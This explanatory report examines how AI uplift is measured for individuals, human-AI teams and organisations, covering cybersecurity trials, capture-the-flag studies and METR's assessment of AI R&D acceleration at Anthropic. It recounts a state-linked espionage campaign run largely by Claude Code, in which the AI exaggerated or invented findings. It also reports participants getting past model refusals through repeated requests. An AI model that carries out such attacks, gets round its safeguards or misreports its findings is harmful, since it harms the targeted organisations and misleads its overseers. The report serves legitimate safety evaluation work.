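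| Standard for the main result | Registered before the trial, with some later changes | Stated, but without saying when Anthropic set it |
| Who paid | Grants, including one from the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum | The model's developer |

After the laboratory trial ended, the researchers lowered the amount of harmless virus that counted as success, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original target. They made the change before they knew which samples came from which group, which makes it less likely that they chose the new target to improve the result.

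The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for claims of a new effect. With a one-sided test, detecting an increase from 5% to 10% would then take about 820 people per group instead of 470. That threshold may be too strict for a safety decision, because a company that waits for such strong evidence of uplift could release a dangerous model in the meantime. It makes more sense to act on the upper end of the plausible range of uplift.

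Another item is a template for stating a result, with fields for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, it would read roughly: "Among adults with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed completion of three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −10 to +7), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks." Applying the result to experts, newer models or longer projects would require further evidence.

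## Measuring people working with models in cybersecurity

In the laboratory trials, people had to handle cells and liquids themselves, however good the AI's advice was. Breaking into a computer requires no such physical work. A person can type every command, approve commands that the AI writes, or start the system and leave it to run, so the human share of the work can shrink towards zero. Researchers can also give the same task to people alone, people with AI, and an AI system alone.

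Most of these comparisons use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a competitor finds a deliberate weakness in a program or computer and recovers hidden text called the flag. A flag is either right or wrong, so scoring doesn't depend on judgement. The drawback is that every challenge has a solution, and usually nobody is defending the computer.

A person who can start a capable system can also let it run without intervening. A novice using the system should therefore do at least as well as the same system running autonomously, which can be written as P(h, m, s) ≥ P(–, m, s). However, people often intervene in ways that make the result worse, and then the inequality may not hold.

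### Randomised trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps from first access to final goal. Half of the participants could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

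On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates weren't statistically significant, which leaves a lot of room for error. For example, if 38% of 40 novices with AI finished and 20% of 40 without it did, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. (Those group sizes and rates are invented.)

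Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. Counting only finishers may also understate the speedup. If AI helps slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times make the AI group slower on average.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than an advantage at every step. As in the computer trial in biology, the models still had safeguards. They refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

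A month after publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up with a very different result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running newer models.

| | Randomised trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots of 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Who did the work | Participants, in up to eight hours | The system, with a person stepping in when a process hung |
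| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Solved, each in under an hour |
| Unit | Human–AI team | System |

The follow-up cost less than $20 in model use, and the prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. They inferred this without testing novices again, but the inference is a good one because the person has so little left to do.

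The model, the scaffold and the human role all changed at once, so it is harder to tell why the result changed. Running Claude Code with a 2025 model would show how much the scaffold added, and giving it to novices would show whether they interfere. In one run, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Testers should reset every target between runs.

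Companies' own reports provided little additional evidence when the trial began. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial, which was in biology.

### People and agents in the same competition

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university contest. The 17 challenges were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Participants had a chat assistant that offered three Claude models and recorded their conversations. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents with each of those models, for a total of 12 configurations, with up to three attempts per challenge.

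| Who attempted the challenges | Result |
|---|---|
| People with little experience of hacking contests or AI | 85% solved one challenge or none |
| People with little hacking expertise but more AI experience | 91% solved more than one |
| People with hacking expertise but little AI experience | 2 of 3 solved one or none |
| Best agent, with Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17, enough for second place |
| Same agent, with the weaker Haiku 3.5 | 3 of 17 |
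| Best agent, with occasional human help afterwards | 14 of 17, enough for first place |

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically returned the output about 23 seconds later. Many did little more than copy commands and output between the AI and the computer.

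Human direction helped when people had an idea or observation to contribute, such as a theory about the weakness or an odd delay in a server's replies. People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, and those with less in 27%. Some of the weakest competitors kept repeating the same request, hoping for a lucky answer, which worked only 13% of the time. One complete beginner did much better by asking the AI to explain unfamiliar ideas and using the explanations in later requests.

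Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the experienced group had also had more practice at challenges. The study therefore doesn't show that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking. It also had no control group without AI, so it can't be used to estimate uplift.

Comparing the teams with the agents is more informative. The best agent beat all but one of the human teams, even though participants had access to the same models. The teams it beat did worse with AI than the agent did alone, which points to negative synergy regardless of how they would have done without AI. Some of the gap is due to software, because the agent could install tools and run commands itself, while the chat assistant relied on a person to do so. The agent that placed second was also the best of 12 configurations, half of which solved three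 challenges or fewer.

The best agent's developers later returned to the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two with their help. In one, a person stopped the agent from repeatedly trying to run a program that needed a screen, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. Calcalist reported that agents in a study by Irregular showed a similar weakness. They kept trying variations of a failed method, while people switched to a different approach.

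This looks like positive synergy, but the agent also got another attempt, with help from people who knew how it had failed. A fairer test would give the agent the same extra time without help. A better scaffold could also supply the screen and the file, and the agent might then not need a person for that challenge.

Larger contests still have the problem that teams choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 contest. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the ratio was 1.7 (27% against 16%). More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, so casual entrants may explain much of the overall gap. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

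In a later contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. Hack The Box, which ran both contests, doesn't claim that the agents caused the high rankings.

### One novice over a year

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student for almost a year. The student, who had never entered a hacking contest, used an AI agent on five challenges from an Austrian competition. The researchers compared the results with a survey of 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges the year before, though not all had tried each one.

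| Challenge | Novice with AI | Average time for earlier competitors | Earlier competitors who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 89% of 18 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | All 7 |
| Nokia (easy) | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | All 10 |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 1 of 4 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 2 of 4 |

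The novice tried more approaches than the average competitor on every challenge, but spent less time on each. In CorpoFeed, the slowest success, the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly and the novice had to do a calculation by hand. A long case study is useful for finding such obstacles, which a success rate would not show.

The student's result can't show how much the AI helped, because nobody knows how the same person would have done without it. The student had about six years of IT work experience, practised on other challenges first, and is one of the paper's two authors. Many of the earlier competitors also used AI in their security work, and they reported their own times afterwards. Schachner and Wachter sensibly ran no significance tests, since they had only one participant. Even if researchers picked a novice at random and that person succeeded, the success rate among all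 novices could still be as low as 5%, because at that rate a randomly picked novice would succeed one time in 20.

### Measuring the human share

An assessor needs to record what people actually do, because "with human oversight" can describe an expert who steers every step or someone who occasionally presses a key. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes competitors who appeared to be running AI systems they couldn't fully supervise or predict.

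| Measure | How to get it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per attempt | Count each human action and note its type | A routine approval counts as much as a decisive hint |
| Expert minutes per success | Divide all expert time by the number of successes | Time spent by people who aren't experts |
| Decisions reserved for people | List the points where the system waits for a person | Whether the person's decision improves the result |
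| Success at each level of help | Repeat the task with no help, technical repairs only, occasional hints and full collaboration | How much the help costs |

People can intervene often without contributing much. In the university contest, people typically took about 14 seconds to approve or carry out the AI's suggested next step. An assessor can test whether such decisions matter by letting the system proceed without approval on a practice network. If the success rate stays the same, the approvals weren't necessary for success, though an attacker might still want them for other reasons, such as avoiding detection.

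Expert time should include failed attempts and preparation:

Expert minutes per success = (preparation + expert time on all attempts) ÷ number of successes

AISI's estimates of task length measure something else, namely how long an expert would need to do the task without the AI.

Testing several levels of human help also prevents a trivial action from deciding whether a model meets a threshold. In RAND's follow-up, a person dealt with hung processes, so the runs weren't strictly "without human intervention", as some company thresholds require. But a short program might well do that job, so it would be odd to place a model below a threshold because a person did it.

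### When success stays the same but expert time falls

Suppose the lock company hires a security expert to attack copies of its network, first with last year's AI and then with a new one. The expert makes 20 attempts with each.

| | Last year's AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Expert time per attempt | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Expert time per success | 20 hours | 2 hours |
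| Expected successes from 200 hours of expert time | 10 | 100 |

If the company's threshold is a 60% success rate, both AIs are below it by the same margin. Measured by success rate, the new AI provides no uplift over the old one. Yet a criminal group with one expert and plenty of targets could break into ten times as many networks with the new AI.

The tenfold increase occurs only if expert time is what limits the group. If the group has only 20 suitable targets, it still expects 10 successes but saves 180 hours. Ten times as many attempts also cost ten times as much in model use and give defenders more chances to notice.

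Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations rely on the scarcity of skilled attackers. A software company with 50 staff may be safe mainly because anyone able to break in has more valuable targets. Irregular criticises tests that focus on whether a model can complete an attack alone, because they can miss progress on the steps that take experts' time. Irregular's own method of turning success rates into capability levels has a similar gap, because it doesn't count the human time each success takes.

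A company could add a threshold for successes per expert hour, a rate that rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in this example. A cheaper option is to limit the expert's time. With two hours per attempt, the expert would probably fail most attempts with the old AI but still succeed in about half with the new one. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to removing bottlenecks to scaling operations, so either measure would fit its wording better than a success rate with no time limit.

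### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real operation by a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets, approved the move from gathering information to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. In a summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

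In one of the full account's two examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the combined time. Anthropic doesn't say whether its overall estimate counts hours, tasks or requests, which could change the figure a lot. The human share would be much larger if it were measured by the number of critical decisions.

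These figures also leave out most of the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. If building it took 600 hours (an invented figure) and the group used it on 30 targets, the preparation would add 20 hours of human time per target, far more than the minutes spent on approvals. People also had to check Claude's findings, because it exaggerated some and made up others.

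Klein estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. If one operator replaced ten, the saving in labour, not counting preparation, would be about 90%, as in the lock company's test. The operation would still not meet a threshold that requires an attack without human intervention.

Outsiders found the account hard to check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attack. Murray (2025) made the same criticism in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that nobody outside knew how often people had to intervene, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with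 partners.

Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the day after publication it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction shows why the missing detail matters. The account is good evidence that people used an AI agent for much of a real operation, since Anthropic could see the activity on its own service. Its percentages are much weaker evidence, because nobody else can recalculate them without the logs.

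Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals and lone individuals have since adopted the same way of working, with people still setting targets and reviewing what the AI takes. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are. But free software now reproduces much of the scaffold that the 2025 group had to build, which reduces the largest human effort in Klein's account.

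## Measuring AI's effect on a whole research organisation

Suppose the lock company's thirty locksmiths finished 100 jobs a week last year, and the firm now finishes 160. The locksmiths have the app, but the firm has also hired six more people and moved its stockroom closer to town. The new staff might explain 20 of the extra jobs. It is much harder to tell how many of the other 40 came from the app.

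AI companies have the same difficulty with their own research. A new model depends on a company's staff, existing models, computing power and working methods. If AI writes code ten times faster but experiments still have to wait for chips, better models won't arrive ten times sooner. The danger also depends on how fast the whole company develops models, because new abilities could appear faster than staff can find and reduce the risks. For this reason, the thresholds for AI-driven research at Anthropic and OpenAI partly use the organisation as their unit, unlike most of their thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.

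### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. It could apply to energy, robotics or weapons, but for now the company assesses only AI research. One of the two ways to meet the threshold is replacement, which requires models that could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". If those people cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do the same work for $5 billion would count, even if the company kept all its staff.

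The other is acceleration, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. "Plausible" is a low bar, which makes sense for a warning because progress could be much faster by the time a company had proof of the cause.

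OpenAI's High level applies to a model whose effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or a much faster pace of model development. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the faster pace a lagging one, since the pace can be measured only after development has sped up.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Comparison | Unit |
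|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replacement | Models could do all the researchers' and engineers' work at competitive cost | The company's research staff | System |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The pace without much help from AI | Organisation |
| OpenAI: High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Organisation |
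| OpenAI: Critical, agent | A superhuman research-scientist agent | None stated | System |
| OpenAI: Critical, pace | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, for several months | The pace in 2024 | Organisation |

The High level requires stronger security, and the Critical level requires the same halt in development as it does in cybersecurity. An assessor could test for the High level by studying one researcher at a time, but if two researchers' assistants solved the same problem, adding up the results would count that gain twice.

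### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

Anthropic measures progress as an "effective scale-up", which combines extra computing power with algorithms that use it more efficiently. In its example of a normal year, each improves threefold:

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gains multiply:

9 × 9 = 81

If a normal year of progress is a 9-fold scale-up, an 18-fold scale-up would represent only about 1.3 normal years. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, one year's scale-up would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

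If AI speeds up research but computing power still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). Since 27 is 3³, researchers have to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

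pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

All three quantities are relative to their normal trend. If computing power stays on trend, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour (3²). Doubling researchers' productivity raises the pace of algorithmic progress only √2 times, or about 1.4. The year's total scale-up is then 3 × 3^1.4, or roughly 14-fold, which is about 20% faster than normal. If giving every researcher an assistant has about the same effect as doubling their productivity, OpenAI's High level could therefore come well before Anthropic's acceleration threshold.

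Cotra allows for uncertainty in the size of the acceleration and estimates that it would require about four to nine times as much labour. The figure rises to perhaps ten after several months of faster progress, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The model's equal weighting of labour and computing power is an assumption. If experiments depended more on computing power than on labour, the same acceleration would require even more labour.

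### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, but METR took no payment.

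METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores:

| How METR made the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
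| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. These explanations have opposite implications for the 1.9 estimate, so the gap is a good reason to doubt its precision.

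An outsider who tests only released products may miss part of the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and little change in pace otherwise. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

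The index also measures something narrower than Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the company's progress in overall capabilities. The index's scores come from tests of individual systems, most of them on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complicated work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, these figures imply that it would have reached 1.2 without AI:

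1 + (20% × 1) = 1.2

AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The baseline matters because Anthropic's test refers to both the rate it would expect and its past record. Progress has not yet doubled if the expected rate is 1.2, but it has if the expected rate is the old rate of 1. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, judged from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is much larger than the difference between 1.7 and 2, so the calculation can't establish whether it has.

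Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe the important redactions, at least in general terms. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

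This arrangement is reasonable for protecting research secrets, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about the cause. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. This is a small reason to trust their judgement, because they were less likely to have read an expected result into ambiguous data.

### How Anthropic decided it had met the threshold

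Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of its August risk report. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the acceleration had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Given the uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and the public wording suggested a larger safety margin than the estimates supported.

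METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning about where research is heading.

Anthropic then addressed the threshold in filings for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a passage Cotra quotes from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reports that in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed eight days later, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current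 models". The day before the second filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, which gives it more time to prepare. But no test of a current model can confirm it. Outsiders could judge the forecast better if Anthropic published the pace it predicted, when it expected to reach that pace, and how much of the change it attributed to AI.

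For this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research and outside review of its published risk reports. Most of these measures apply to the whole company, so they suit a threshold whose unit of analysis is the organisation.

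### What studies of individuals add

In 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial in which tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The trial studied experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't contradict the later assessment of Anthropic, where different people were using much newer models.

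METR tried to repeat the work with later tools. In February 2026, it reported some signs of a speedup and thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but it called the new data very weak evidence of how much more (METR, 2026). It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. If the people who gained most from AI were also the least willing to work without it for $50, the study would understate the benefit.

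Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. If a developer starts three one-hour tasks together and finishes them all in an hour, recording an hour for each task would miss the threefold increase in output.

Surveys don't require timing anyone, but they depend on people's guesses. METR (2026) asked AI users separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. The distinction matters because people may use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR considers surveys a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence, since people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

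A survey of Anthropic's own staff is weak evidence about the company's pace. METR (2026) criticised the sample size of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report, as well as the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

Even a precise answer about "productivity" can be misleading. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing that much help. Cotra later cited informal reports from staff of a roughly 12-fold gain,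 close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra had estimated. Both numbers are too uncertain for their similarity to be strong evidence that either is right.

Computer records can replace people's guesses, but they may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a July analysis, METR (2026) assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and concluded that researchers' total output had more than doubled. If coding is half of research and the inputs combine as in Cotra's model, total output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, however, useful code has grown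 only fourfold and total output only doubles.

| Unit | Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous runs on research tasks | Which tasks AI can do without a person | Whether those tasks were holding up the company |
| Human–AI team | A trial of developers with and without AI | Whether AI caused a change in the time tasks take | Delays elsewhere, such as queues for computing power |
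| Organisation | Progress across several generations of models | Whether the company is moving faster | How much of the change AI caused |

### Why cause is harder to establish for an organisation

A trial of developers can compare work done with and without AI over the same period. Anthropic is a single organisation, so METR had to compare it with its own past and then judge what else had changed. Other AI companies make poor controls because they also use AI in their research. If AI doubled the pace of research at every company, comparing them would show no effect.

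An earlier acceleration across the industry shows how hard it is to separate causes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found on three of four measures of capability a much faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But within the same few months, companies had also begun using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them. A before-and-after comparison can't show which of these changes mattered most. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, so whether there was an acceleration also depends on the measure chosen.

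A company could learn more by introducing a new model to its research teams in random order over two months. If the teams with early access finished comparable experiments sooner, AI would be the likely reason. The lock company could do the same by putting the app in half its vans in January and the rest in March.

The comparison would still be imperfect, because teams share code and computing power. Teams without the new model might benefit from tools that other teams built with it, or have fewer chips because those teams use more. Many teams also contribute to the company's main models, so it can't build one with AI and an otherwise identical one without it. The experiment could estimate how much AI speeds up individual projects, but estimating its effect on the whole company would require a model like Cotra's.

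## Turning results for several units into one threshold decision

In this invented example, the lock company has results for several units and must decide whether its new model needs stronger safeguards. The model crosses the company's threshold if it "gives novices expert-level performance". The test task is to study photographs of a difficult lock and write a correct plan for opening it.

| Who or what did the task | Successes | Rate | At or above the experts' 50%? |
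|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 10 of 20 | 50% | Sets the standard |
| Novices with the internet | 4 of 40 | 10% | No |
| Novices with AI | 12 of 40 | 30% | No |
| System alone, plain scaffold | 25 of 100 | 25% | No |
| System alone, tuned scaffold | 55 of 100 | 55% | Yes |
| Experts with AI | 14 of 20 | 70% | Yes, but they aren't novices |

Everyone who had AI used the plain scaffold. Read literally, the threshold is about novices with AI, so the model falls short by 20 percentage points. AI tripled the novices' success rate and closed half the gap to the experts, but partial progress doesn't count towards the threshold. The tuned system meets the threshold, but with no novice involved. If "expert" means an expert who also has AI, the standard rises to 70% and the tuned system falls short too.

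The standard is also uncertain. With 10 successes among 20 experts, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from about 30% to 70%, so the tuned system's 5-point lead is very weak evidence that it is better. Testing more experts would make every comparison in the table more precise, and would probably be a better use of money than another few hundred automated runs.

### When one result bounds another

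One unit's result sets a floor for another if the second can always do what the first did. Someone with the tuned scaffold can still run the plain one, so the best system can't be worse than the plain one. A novice who can hand the whole task to the tuned system could likewise reach 55%. Novices in the trial reached 30%, but they had one scaffold and limited time, so 55% is the safer estimate of what they could reach.

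This floor depends on novices being able to get the tuned scaffold, pay for its tokens and let it run without interfering. A burglar with months to practise may well learn to do that. A hardware shop deciding whether to buy the app should care more about what its staff actually do with it.

Ceilings are harder to establish. The 70% that experts scored with AI is a plausible ceiling for novices with the same scaffold, because an expert could in principle do anything a novice does. But novices might score higher if experts distrust the app and overrule good advice that novices would accept.

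If the threshold concerns opening doors instead of writing plans, the tuned system's score is no longer a floor. Somebody has to do the physical work:

P(door opens) = P(plan is right) × P(person carries it out, given a right plan)

If novices can carry out a right plan 20% of the time, relying on the tuned system gets them through 11% of doors (0.55 × 20%). Experts who carry out 90% of their own right plans get through 45%. Novices who depend on the system's plan can now get through at most 55%, so to match the experts they would have to carry out about 82% of right plans (45 ÷ 55). The app might help them do so by looking at photographs as they work, but only a trial with people could establish how much. Hong and colleagues' large laboratory trial in biology is a reason not to assume that it would help, since AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished.

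### Testing the bound against research on synergy

People working with an AI don't always rely on whichever of the two is better. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI alone was better.

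One experiment in their collection used the same design for several tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. Novices using the tuned lock system would therefore probably score below 55%, even though they could score 55% by letting the system work without intervening. A trial would then understate what a more trusting novice could do.

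Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, which makes the agreement between the two analyses more convincing.

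Synergy tended to be higher when people and AI did different parts of a task, although this comparison can't establish cause. This gives some reason to expect more from teams on physical tasks, where the work has to be divided. However, the 2024 analysis left out tasks that people or AI could not do alone, so it can't show how the bound applies to opening doors.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* explains the pattern through the errors that each side corrects. If the person keeps any answer on which both agree, then:

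joint rate = AI's rate + AI errors the person corrects − right AI answers the person rejects

All three are shares of the total number of tasks. A novice who is right 10% of the time has few corrections to offer. If the novice's errors are unrelated to the system's, choosing perfectly between the two answers gives at most:

1 − (0.90 × 0.45) = 59.5%

For an expert who is right half the time, the limit is 1 − (0.50 × 0.45), or 77.5%. So by choosing between their own answers and the tuned system's, novices could gain only 4.5 points over the system, while experts could gain 22.5. In seven clinical case studies, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* also found a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI that is much better than they are. If that happens as models improve, the team's result should move closer to the system's.

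People who converse with the AI can do more than choose between two answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* analysed 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They got 55.5% right alone and gained about 16 percentage points by working with a small Llama model that scored 39% by itself. They improved even on questions the model couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, people received AI advice that they couldn't discuss. Nearly all their gains came from accepting the AI's right answers, and they did worse with the AI than without it on every question it got wrong.

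The conversation results are good evidence that a team can do better than either of its members alone. But they come from older models, and better elicitation might have let the AI solve more of the questions alone. The lock company should therefore treat 55% as a floor for what novices could achieve on written plans.

### Drafting the threshold for each unit

The company could remove some of the ambiguity by stating the unit of analysis in the threshold. Each draft below uses experts working without AI as the standard, and each test runs with safeguards off.

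| Unit | Draft wording | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "With the best scaffold an outsider could build for $10,000, the model writes correct plans at least as often as experts." | 55% | Yes |
| System | "With the scaffold we sell, the system writes correct plans at least as often as experts, without human help." | 25% | No |
| Human–AI team | "Novices with the system and four hours' training write correct plans at least as often as experts." | 30% | No |

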